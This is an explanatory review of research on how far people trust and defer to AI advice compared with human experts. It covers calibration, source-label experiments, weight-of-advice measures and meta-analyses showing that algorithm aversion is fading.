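# How much authority people give AI systems, and whether their trust tracks reliability

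## What do authority, trust and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

People who get an answer from an AI system judge the source as well as the answer, as they would with a doctor or a stranger on a forum. These systems are now mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write replies by predicting one word after another. A wrong reply can read as smoothly as a right one, so users who don't know the subject must judge it mostly by what they believe about its source. Psychologists and engineers studied such beliefs long before chatbots, in people using autopilots and factory controllers, and they distinguish several things that people usually just call "trust".

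Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot, and then a pharmacist, whether she can safely take ibuprofen for a headache. Both tell her to take paracetamol instead. She may accept the pharmacist's answer as final but want to confirm the chatbot's. If so, she sees the pharmacist as having more authority. Perceived authority is the degree to which a person treats a source as entitled to be believed on a question without checking. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or act well when a person depends on it. She might expect the chatbot to be right nine times in ten and still think it has no standing to settle a question about her medicine. Reliance is a behaviour. If the pharmacy had been closed and she had bought paracetamol on the chatbot's advice alone, she would have relied on the chatbot, even if she said she didn't trust it.

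Authority and trust overlap. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a survey of 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26. They answered standard questions about trust in automation, then questions about deference, such as whether an AI could replace experts and whether they would follow a navigation system over a friend's directions. People who trusted automation more tended to defer slightly more. The significant correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.26, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlations are probably weak partly because several of the deference measures rest on a single question, which makes them noisy.

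The distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on. It treats trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, which leads to actual reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

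Studies of language models also find a gap between how much people say they trust AI and how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores for trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI's shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it more than on human experts, whom they trusted more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated chatbot advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their decisions about donating money did not differ between the two. Those decisions also did not differ from those of people who had no adviser, so the experiment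 cannot show whether higher ratings would affect behaviour in situations where advice does influence people.

### What makes a source seem worth believing

Laypeople mostly cannot check a scientific claim for themselves, so they ask whom to believe. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, wanted to know what that judgement consists of. They had 237 people read a made-up blog post by a scientist about a made-up drug, and rate the author on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three clusters:

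- expertise (competent, qualified, experienced)
- integrity (honest, sincere, fair)
- benevolence (moral, responsible, considerate)

Integrity and benevolence correlated fairly closely (0.63), but expertise and benevolence much less so (0.37). A reader can therefore think an expert highly competent and still suspect the expert's intentions, as a customer might with a pharmacist who recommends the expensive brand.

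It is less clear what honesty or good will would mean in a machine. Lee and See translate the three parts of trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that method suits the task) and purpose (why its designers built it). A chatbot's purpose depends on the aims of the company behind it.

Many people skip this assessment and fall back on a stereotype. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested it with 160 online participants, as Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes. Each participant used either a human or a computerised chat agent to find a plane ticket, and the agent then asked for a credit card number. Those who believed in the superiority of machines were readier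 to give the number to the machine. For those who did not, the kind of agent made no difference. (The outcome was what people said they would do; it was not an actual payment.)

The stereotype also has a negative side. *Machine heuristic* (2024) develops a seven-question scale for the belief from three surveys of 1,129 people in total. It lists "rigid" and "superfluous" among the labels people attach to machines, along with "expert", "efficient" and "fair". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive machine heuristic from a negative one, the assumption that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. A patient with the positive version believes that software never forgets a drug interaction, while one with the negative version believes that it cannot weigh up her particular case.

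The scale used to measure belief in the heuristic may partly measure a general readiness to believe, rather than beliefs about machines. In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), 233 people saw a short news post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed in the heuristic gave higher credibility ratings, but across the whole sample ratings did not differ significantly between the human and the bot. They differed only among the strongest believers, in an analysis added afterwards.

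### The prestige premium and the weight of advice

If the pharmacist and the chatbot had used exactly the same words, any difference in how far the woman believed them would have come from the source. Experimenters arrange this on purpose. They take one text, show it to randomly chosen groups under different source labels (statements of who or what wrote it), and subtract:

prestige premium = average rating under label A − average rating under label B

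The premium is the extra weight a message gets because of its supposed source. It can be negative, and it depends on which sources are compared. People could give a message more weight if it came from an AI than from an anonymous stranger, but less than if it came from a doctor. The premium also depends on the audience. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes an experiment in which people around the world rated seemingly profound statements as more profound when they were attributed to a scientist than to a guru. The gap was widest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in statements from both sources.

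Calling a text credible costs a participant nothing, and so a second family of experiments looks at whether people change their own answers. A participant makes an estimate, sees advice, and estimates again. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards an adviser's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 60, and settles on 55, the weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people give a machine's judgement less weight than a person's, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. A cruder measure, for questions with a fixed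 set of answers, is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

The ratio can take extreme values when the first guess is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 59, hears 60 and ends at 55 scores −4. Researchers limit these values in different ways. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants in each condition, drops rounds where the first guess and the advice are less than five units apart and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. This gives average weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Another estimate from the same experiment gives more influence to rounds with large gaps and puts the human expert at 0.55. The choice of method therefore moved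 the expert's figure by nearly twice the difference between the expert and the company's AI, so small differences in weight of advice between two studies mean little.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, combined the two designs. Participants moved a slider to answer questions such as which of two cities a photograph showed, then saw advice and could move the slider again. Some saw the advice beside an icon of a person, others beside an icon of a computer, and all were told that the adviser was 80% accurate. Both groups got the same advice, which was the average of about 50 earlier human participants' answers. The label changed how often people moved the slider after seeing the advice, but when they did move it, they moved it by similar amounts for either source.

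People thus seem to decide first whether to use advice at all, and then how much weight to give it. In these experiments, they changed between 34% and 54.5% of their answers, depending on the task. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that four people in ten adopted the advice completely and six ignored it, with nobody moving 40% of the way towards it.

### Calibration, and why an average does not measure it

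Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how reliable the system is, so unlike the measures above, it takes into account whether the advice was good. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of overtrust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe some paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

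Lee and See add two further requirements. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability; it is poor if a system's capability changes a lot but the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust a chatbot to edit a letter but not to calculate a drug dose.

These additions are needed because a user can look well calibrated on average even if they can barely detect errors. For example, Ana and Ben might each ask a chatbot 400 questions and each get 300 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

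| | Right answers followed (of 300) | Wrong answers followed (of 100) | All answers followed (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 240 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 310 (77.5%) |
| Ben | 285 (95%) | 25 (25%) | 310 (77.5%) |

Ana and Ben both followed the chatbot 77.5% of the time, close to its 75% accuracy, but Ana barely told right answers from wrong ones. If she had picked 310 answers to follow at random, she could have expected about 232 right ones and 78 wrong ones, hardly worse than her actual result. She followed 70 wrong answers (overreliance), compared with Ben's 25, and rejected 60 right answers (underreliance), compared with his 15. If both had rated their trust in the chatbot at five out of seven, you couldn't see these differences from their ratings.

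Much research nonetheless uses that kind of single overall rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed studies of the alternative, appropriate reliance, by which they mean that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI cannot establish this. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met their criteria, which included measuring appropriate reliance objectively.

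However, scoring Ana and Ben requires somebody to know which answers were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths is shorter, gets a correct answer, follows it into a storm with no trees for shelter, and falls. The hiker's trust was well calibrated on the question of distance, but no answer key covers whether taking the shorter path was wise. Their objection does not apply to the drug question, which has an answer in the reference books, but it does apply to much of what people ask chatbots about work, money or family. Calibration figures come from tasks with known answers, and we can only assume that they carry over to open-ended advice.

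### Doubting, checking and acting

A complete record of which answers Ana followed wouldn't show how she came to follow them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) breaks the process into steps. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. It can start from something odd in the answer, or from knowing that a type of content, such as dosages or citations, is error-prone. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, and people can attempt it and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what they decide.

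Each step can happen without the others. The woman with the headache might doubt the chatbot but follow its advice anyway because it is late. She might look up the drug and misread the page. Or she might find nothing wrong with the advice but reject it because she dislikes chatbots in general.

Most studies measure only reliance, the last step in this process. All 18 studies that Blanchard and his co-authors tabulate examine reliance, but six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning label makes people follow an AI less, researchers usually cannot tell whether people became more doubtful, checked more, or discounted all its answers, including the correct ones.

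### What each kind of study can show

Opinion surveys record people's attitudes. They reach large, representative samples and can repeat the same question for years, which no laboratory study does. Pollsters often condense the results into net trust, the percentage who trust something minus the percentage who distrust it. This loses information, because net trust is +10 both when 45% trust and 35% distrust, and when 15% trust, 5% distrust and everyone else is undecided.

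Experiments with source labels are the best evidence on cause, because only the label differs between the groups. Their usual weakness is the outcome measure, often a rating of one short text that the participant had no reason to care about. Advice-taking experiments observe behaviour, sometimes with money at stake, and can separate overreliance from underreliance if the researchers know the right answers. However, their tasks are artificial, such as consulting an AI about the art period of a painting and responding with a slider.

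Records of real conversations avoid that artificiality. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to sort 489,283 chatbot replies by what the user wrote next. When users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Otherwise they carried on, which counts as acceptance. But the logs contain only what people typed. If the woman with the headache closed the chat and phoned her pharmacist, her exchange would not be counted, because it has no next message. If she phoned and then came back to ask how much paracetamol to take, it would count as acceptance.

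## Are the same words believed more when credited to an AI or to an expert?

People usually believe the same words more when they are credited to an expert. In experiments with source labels, readers rate health and science advice lower when it is credited to an AI than when it is credited to a doctor or scientist. Most of the gaps are between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 to 0.5), the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary. At d = 0.3, a randomly chosen reader who saw the doctor's name would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI's name about 58 times in 100.

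It is less clear whether people believe a text less when it is credited to an AI than when no author is named, or whether people who rate AI advice lower also follow it less.

### Doctors, scientists and a vaccination committee

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), the benchmark for later work, reports two experiments. Participants read four short question-and-answer exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had corrected and extended them. One group was told the answers came from a physician, another from an AI, and a third from both.

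The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated the advice as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) when it was credited to the physician rather than the AI, but as equally easy to understand. A blanket dislike of AI would have lowered all three ratings. The second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the AI's advice (d of at least 0.31). The data were collected before July 2024, when the paper appeared.

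A German research team found the same order with arguments for flu vaccination. First, 294 people rated eight arguments, four from ChatGPT and four from German health bodies, without knowing who wrote them. The health bodies' arguments scored higher overall, although ChatGPT's did about as well on two of the four topics. The team then showed one of the health bodies' arguments to 1,029 other people, each of whom saw it credited to ChatGPT, to the national vaccination committee, to both, or to nobody. On a five-point scale, readers rated the argument 0.40 points stronger under the committee's name than under ChatGPT's, and they also found it more correct. The researchers collected these data when the free version of ChatGPT still belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and about half of the participants had never used such a tool.

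This gap depended more on what people thought of the experts than on what they thought of AI. It was wider among people who trusted science or the committee, but no narrower among people who trusted AI. This suggests that the committee's good reputation produced much of the gap.

The machine heuristic predicts the opposite result for at least some questions. Another German team tested that prediction in February 2024 with 1,059 people. Participants imagined a friend who wanted to know whether sunscreen with nanoparticles was safe. They read the same information from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a professor who answered questions online. Half saw the text all at once, under headings, while the rest saw it message by message, as in a live chat.

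On seven-point scales, readers rated the professor more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation) and the professor's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96, about a third of a standard deviation). They also judged the professor more objective. The researchers had expected the chatbot to seem more objective, and therefore more trustworthy, because people may suspect a scientist of having opinions or interests. Readers also found the live format more objective than the static text, whether it was credited to the professor or the chatbot. The researchers had expected the live format to seem less objective because it would make the exchange feel human.

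In the team's statistical model, perceived objectivity accounts for most of the professor's advantage. I would not rely on this result, because ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness rose and fell together so closely (a standardised coefficient of 0.85) that both may reflect one overall impression. The evidence that the prediction failed is stronger. One possible reason it failed is that the answer ended by recommending the sunscreen, and people may want a recommendation to be based on a person's judgement.

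Describing an AI as an expert does not seem to make it much more persuasive. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had 199 people in the UK read a dialogue in which Robert is shown a post recommending a made-up stomach medicine. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely he was to take it. The average was 76.8 when the post came from a doctor, 71.2 for an average UK citizen, 57.3 for an AI trained on medical data and 55.8 for a plain AI. The difference between the two AIs was not significant. Human experts were also judged more persuasive than specially trained AIs in finance and politics. However, only about 50 people saw each label, and they predicted Robert's response rather than their own, which could differ if people think others distrust AI more than they do.

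### Does the AI's name cost anything by itself?

Comparing a text credited to a doctor with the same text credited to an AI cannot show whether the AI label lowers trust or the doctor label raises it. That requires another group who see the text with no name on it.

The German vaccination experiment had a group that saw the argument with no name attached, and its ratings fell between those of the other two groups. Readers rated the argument 0.22 points weaker when it was credited to ChatGPT than when it had no name, a barely significant difference. When it was credited to the committee, they rated it about 0.18 points stronger than with no name, which was not significant, but they did rate it significantly more correct.

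The best sample comes from Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. They surveyed 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses rather than taking volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Perhaps part of the drop comes from surprise, which fades once people know that AI writes news articles.

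Two experiments with more recent data found no penalty for AI-labelled text compared with unlabelled text. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 US adults rated advice on matters such as credit card debt and travel insurance. Each piece of advice came in three styles with the same facts, figures and recommendation: the impersonal analysis of an AI assistant, the measured tone of a financial planner, and the chatty first person of an online forum. The researchers varied the label separately, so some participants saw the correct source, some saw a wrong one and some saw none. ChatGPT drafted the AI-style versions with GPT-5.3 Instant, so the experiment probably took place in 2026.

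Without any labels, readers preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten ratings, most of all on how well the advice fitted the person's situation (d = 0.60). Some of what looks like distrust of AI may therefore be a reaction to how AI writes. But AI-style advice scored higher under a planner's label than under no label, both for overall quality and for fit (d = 0.47 for each). Correctly labelling the AI-style advice as AI did not significantly lower any of the ten ratings, and it raised the rating for fit (d = 0.40).

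The 0.47 figure should be treated cautiously because it rests on few people, and Kapadia and colleagues present it as descriptive. The group with wrong labels had 93 members, and only about half of them saw AI-style advice credited to the planner. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a second paper, analyses the same 285 people, so it is not a replication, but its estimates are steadier because it uses all 1,140 of their ratings at once. In that analysis, an expert label raised the perceived knowledge of the source by about 0.23 standard deviations, and an AI label made no significant difference compared with no label.

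The other recent experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), tested whether labels affect people's ability to spot bad reasoning. It gave 505 US participants a brief lesson on logical fallacies, then asked each of them to judge 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. People had written all the comments with some help from AI, but each participant saw all 32 with the same label, which was one of four, or with no label.

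| Label on the comments | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. Readers who saw the human label therefore rated good arguments only about half a point above bad ones, compared with about 1.3 points for readers who saw the AI label. Readers with no label told good from bad as well as those who saw the AI label, so the gap arose because the human label made people more lenient toward bad arguments. Participants who thought a person had led the writing also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have checked less.

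This is the only one of these experiments in which a lower rating was clearly correct. In the others, the text was sound or the researchers had corrected it, so rating it lower because it was credited to an AI meant underrating good advice. But the effect is several times larger than those in most other experiments, and the setting was unusual, since few people judge 32 comments in a row, all from one kind of source, just after a lesson on fallacies. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

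Readers also make different assumptions about unlabelled text. In an experiment on political messages from July 2024, described below, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label adds little information for readers who already suspect that an AI wrote the text. If more people come to assume that unlabelled text is AI-written, the penalty for disclosing AI authorship should shrink, even if opinions of AI don't improve. That might explain why the 2026 experiments found no penalty, but there are too few of them to establish a trend.

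AI advice can still be at least as convincing as human advice despite this discount, because the quality of the text also matters. *Me vs. the machine?* reports that people rated ChatGPT's personal advice above human advice when they did not know the source, and that naming ChatGPT reduced this advantage. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that advice was more credible when credited to a human nurse than to an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more.

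### When a human and an AI share the credit

In medicine, adding a human's name to AI advice has not made people rate it more highly. Reis and colleagues found that people judged advice from a physician and an AI together to be less reliable than advice from a physician alone (d = 0.29), and no more reliable than advice from an AI alone. In the German vaccination experiment, participants rated the committee's argument 0.25 points lower for strength and 0.43 points lower for correctness when it was credited to both the committee and ChatGPT than when it was credited to the committee alone. These ratings were about the same as when ChatGPT alone was credited.

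The penalty extends to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic if they learned that the physician used AI, even if only for administrative work. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 when the AI did administrative work, and to about 3.15 when it helped with diagnosis or treatment.

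In the news comments, by contrast, "human with AI assistance" made readers almost as lenient as "human", while "AI with human assistance" worked much like "AI". When Nahar and colleagues asked what the labels meant, participants took the first to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and the second to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. Readers seem to care whose ideas they are getting. This fits the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, whose joint label described a doctor revising a chatbot's answers. It does not fit the German result, where the committee came first and still lost credibility. People may be less tolerant of AI help in vaccination advice than in comments on the news.

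### How ratings can fall while influence holds

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured changes of opinion as well as ratings. They recruited 1,601 Americans on 1 and 2 July 2024. Each participant said how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in favour of it. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages had a good chance of working. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no author.

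Support rose by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the expert label, and 0.11 points more than people who saw no label. Neither difference was significant, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

The label may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label compared with the expert label runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the AI label could have reduced the message's effect by almost 30%. Compared with no label, the largest loss within the interval is 1.73 points, or about 18%. Older participants moved about three points less when the message was credited to an AI than when it was credited to a human expert.

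Ratings of the messages' accuracy did not differ significantly by label either, so this experiment does not show that an AI label can lower ratings without reducing influence. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. In its 2023 experiments, US participants read suggestions for tackling problems such as pandemics, or for personal goals such as saving money. Participants who knew that an AI had written the text rated its author as less competent than the other participants did. But they rated the text itself no lower, and they were as willing to share it and, for the personal goals, to follow it. In the British survey, too, the AI label made people rate the article as less accurate and reduced their interest in learning more, but it did not change their support for a basic income.

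One of several plausible reasons for the split is that people judge the author by their opinion of AI, but judge the policy by the reasons they have just read. If the chatbot tells the woman with high blood pressure that ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure further, she may think little of chatbots and still find that a good reason not to take it. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result arose because their messages relied on evidence and logic, which can persuade whoever the author is.

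By contrast, *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images did reduce belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a photograph is evidence mainly because a camera recorded a real event, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence.

Some of the split may also arise because a small loss of credibility reduces influence by too little to detect. The British label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 4 points when converted to a scale from 0 to 100. If each point of lost accuracy reduced support for the policy by a fifth of a point, support would fall by 0.8 points. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so it would probably miss an effect of that size.

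People's stated intentions can also differ from their behaviour. Participants in the second medical experiment said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice than the physician's, but when they could save a link to the service that supposedly wrote the advice, 18.5% did so for the AI and 19.3% for the physician. Saving a link is a weak sign of interest and very different from taking medical advice, but *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a similar pattern in a much larger body of evidence. Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI and human communicators equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour. AI was less effective only at changing what people intended to do. The experiments covered very different communicators, from AI newsreaders to live chats, so the average may hide larger effects in particular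 settings.

Some experiments find that words lose influence when they are credited to an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. The safest conclusion is that an AI label often reduces a well-argued text's influence only a little, but sometimes reduces it more.

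### People who choose to ask an AI

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which source each participant saw. Outside the laboratory, people who read a chatbot's answer have usually chosen to ask for it. They may trust AI more than the average participant does, so an average over all participants could misrepresent them. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 use chatbots for health questions. Suppose those 20 rate an answer half a point higher when it is credited to an AI, and the other 80 rate it half a point lower. The average rating will be 0.3 points lower for the AI, even though everyone who uses chatbots for these questions rates its answer higher.

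The evidence on whether users differ this much is mixed. In the medical experiments, people with more favourable attitudes to AI rated its advice more highly. But trust in AI did not narrow the gap in the German vaccination experiment, and experience with AI tools did not change the effect of labels on political messages. These experiments did not observe people who had chosen to consult an AI about a problem of their own.

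Most participants also judged advice meant for somebody else. They read about a friend's sunscreen, a stranger's reflux or a fictional person's savings, and could not ask follow-up questions. A real user describes her own case and gets an answer that takes it into account, which may matter more than who is credited with it. In an experiment described earlier, people who talked with advisers over several turns rated the chatbots as more trustworthy than the humans.

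An expert's name is a demanding comparison, and the person asking often has no expert available. The woman with the headache at eleven at night can choose between the chatbot, a search engine, an old leaflet and a guess. None of these experiments credited the same words to a search engine or an unfamiliar website, so they cannot show whether people would believe an AI more than the sources it most often replaces.

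## For which tasks do people prefer an AI's judgement to a person's, and is that changing?

People tend to prefer an AI's judgement when they think AI does a task better than people and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing a patient usually doesn't. Otherwise, people usually prefer a person, although this preference is weaker in recent studies than in older ones. On average, people prefer human experts to AI but show no preference between AI and non-experts.

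### Why the early findings disagreed

For years, most of the evidence suggested that people distrust algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, and cited earlier studies in which people preferred human forecasts or gave them more weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) then reported six experiments that suggested the opposite, an effect they called "algorithm appreciation". Laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, whether they were making estimates about a picture, forecasting how popular songs would be, or predicting romantic attraction.

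Both results can be true, because the experiments tested different things. Logg and her co-authors mostly compared an algorithm with another person. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another possible explanation, that Logg's participants were making decisions for other people, while many studies that found aversion involved decisions for oneself.

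### Two conditions for preferring an AI

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tested a more general explanation, the capability–personalization framework. Their meta-analysis pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 earlier studies, with 82,078 participants and 93 kinds of decision. Coders rated each kind of decision on how capable AI seemed compared with people and how much the decision called for personal treatment.

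When AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases combined, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). The paper's supplementary tables break down those other cases in several alternative analyses, including one that excludes eight outliers and one that separates high from low ratings at the median. In these breakdowns, positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

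| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Example | d, outliers removed | d, median cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forecasting a product's sales | +0.27 | +0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| No | No | Running an experiment on human participants | −0.47 | −0.70 |
| No | Yes | Psychotherapy | −0.36 | −0.40 |

The first three examples come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists therapy among the tasks for which people want a human who can recognise their circumstances. Therapy is in the last row on the assumption that people also think AI is worse at it.

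Therapy-like tasks, which fail both conditions, don't have the most negative figure in either analysis. Failing one condition seems to be enough to lose people's preference for AI, and failing the second adds little. Better accuracy alone may therefore not win patients over to a medical system, because a patient can accept that software reads skin images better than a dermatologist and still want the dermatologist.

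The same software can also fall into different rows for different people. A recruiter may see sorting CVs as routine work that a machine does well, while an applicant sees it as a personal judgement about her career. Similarly, the woman with high blood pressure could ask whether ibuprofen interacts with her tablets, which sounds like something to look up, or whether she should take it tonight, which sounds like a question about her. On this account, she would trust the chatbot's answer to the first question more than its answer to the second.

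Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, and neither rating predicted when people would prefer AI. This counts against a popular rival explanation, that people trust machines with analytical tasks and other people with emotional ones. Even for analytical tasks that needed no personal treatment, people preferred a human by 0.20.

The framework leaves a lot of variation unexplained. If the true effects in the favourable row follow a bell curve with the spread the tables report, about one study in five there would still find a preference for people. The explanation is also partly circular, because thinking that AI does a job better is close to preferring AI for that job, especially in studies that measured only attitudes. The capability ratings came from coders, who may have seen AI differently from participants in the oldest studies, which date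 from 2000. The newest date from 2022, so these studies don't test the framework on the chatbots people now use every day.

### Is the aversion fading?

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a smaller average aversion, of −0.21. Its full statistical output divides the results by publication date and by what each study measured. In that output, "judgements" are mostly ratings of competence or performance.

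| Published | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, people rated AI as highly as humans on competence but still liked it a little less and chose it a little less often. The early figures are unreliable because only 14 of the 440 effect sizes come from before 2010, and 300 come from 2020 or later. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, says resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can hardly support that, because they include no papers published after 2023.

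A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), found a similar trend. It pooled 287 effect sizes from 119,358 people and found an average of −0.15. After controlling for 21 other features of the studies, including the type of task and whether participants were students, it found that acceptance of AI rose by 0.020 standard deviations a year. At that pace, a gap of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to close.

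Published comparisons have become less unfavourable to AI, but this does not establish that people have changed their minds, because each period's studies used different tasks, participants and machines. Results also depend on whom the AI is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was −0.27 when the AI was compared with an expert and 0.01 when it was compared with a non-expert. Suppose people's attitudes never change, and they always score AI at −0.4 against experts and at 0 against everyone else. If 90% of early studies used experts and only 30% of later ones did, the average would still go from −0.36 to −0.12, which is about the size of the drop in the table.

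Statistical controls such as those of Li and colleagues can remove this problem only for features that somebody recorded, and they cannot fully account for the change in AI itself. The word "algorithm" might refer to a simple formula in a 2005 paper and to a system that recognises tumours in a 2022 one. People who applied the same standard throughout would rightly have rated the tumour system more highly. The fall in aversion would then reflect good calibration rather than growing faith in machines.

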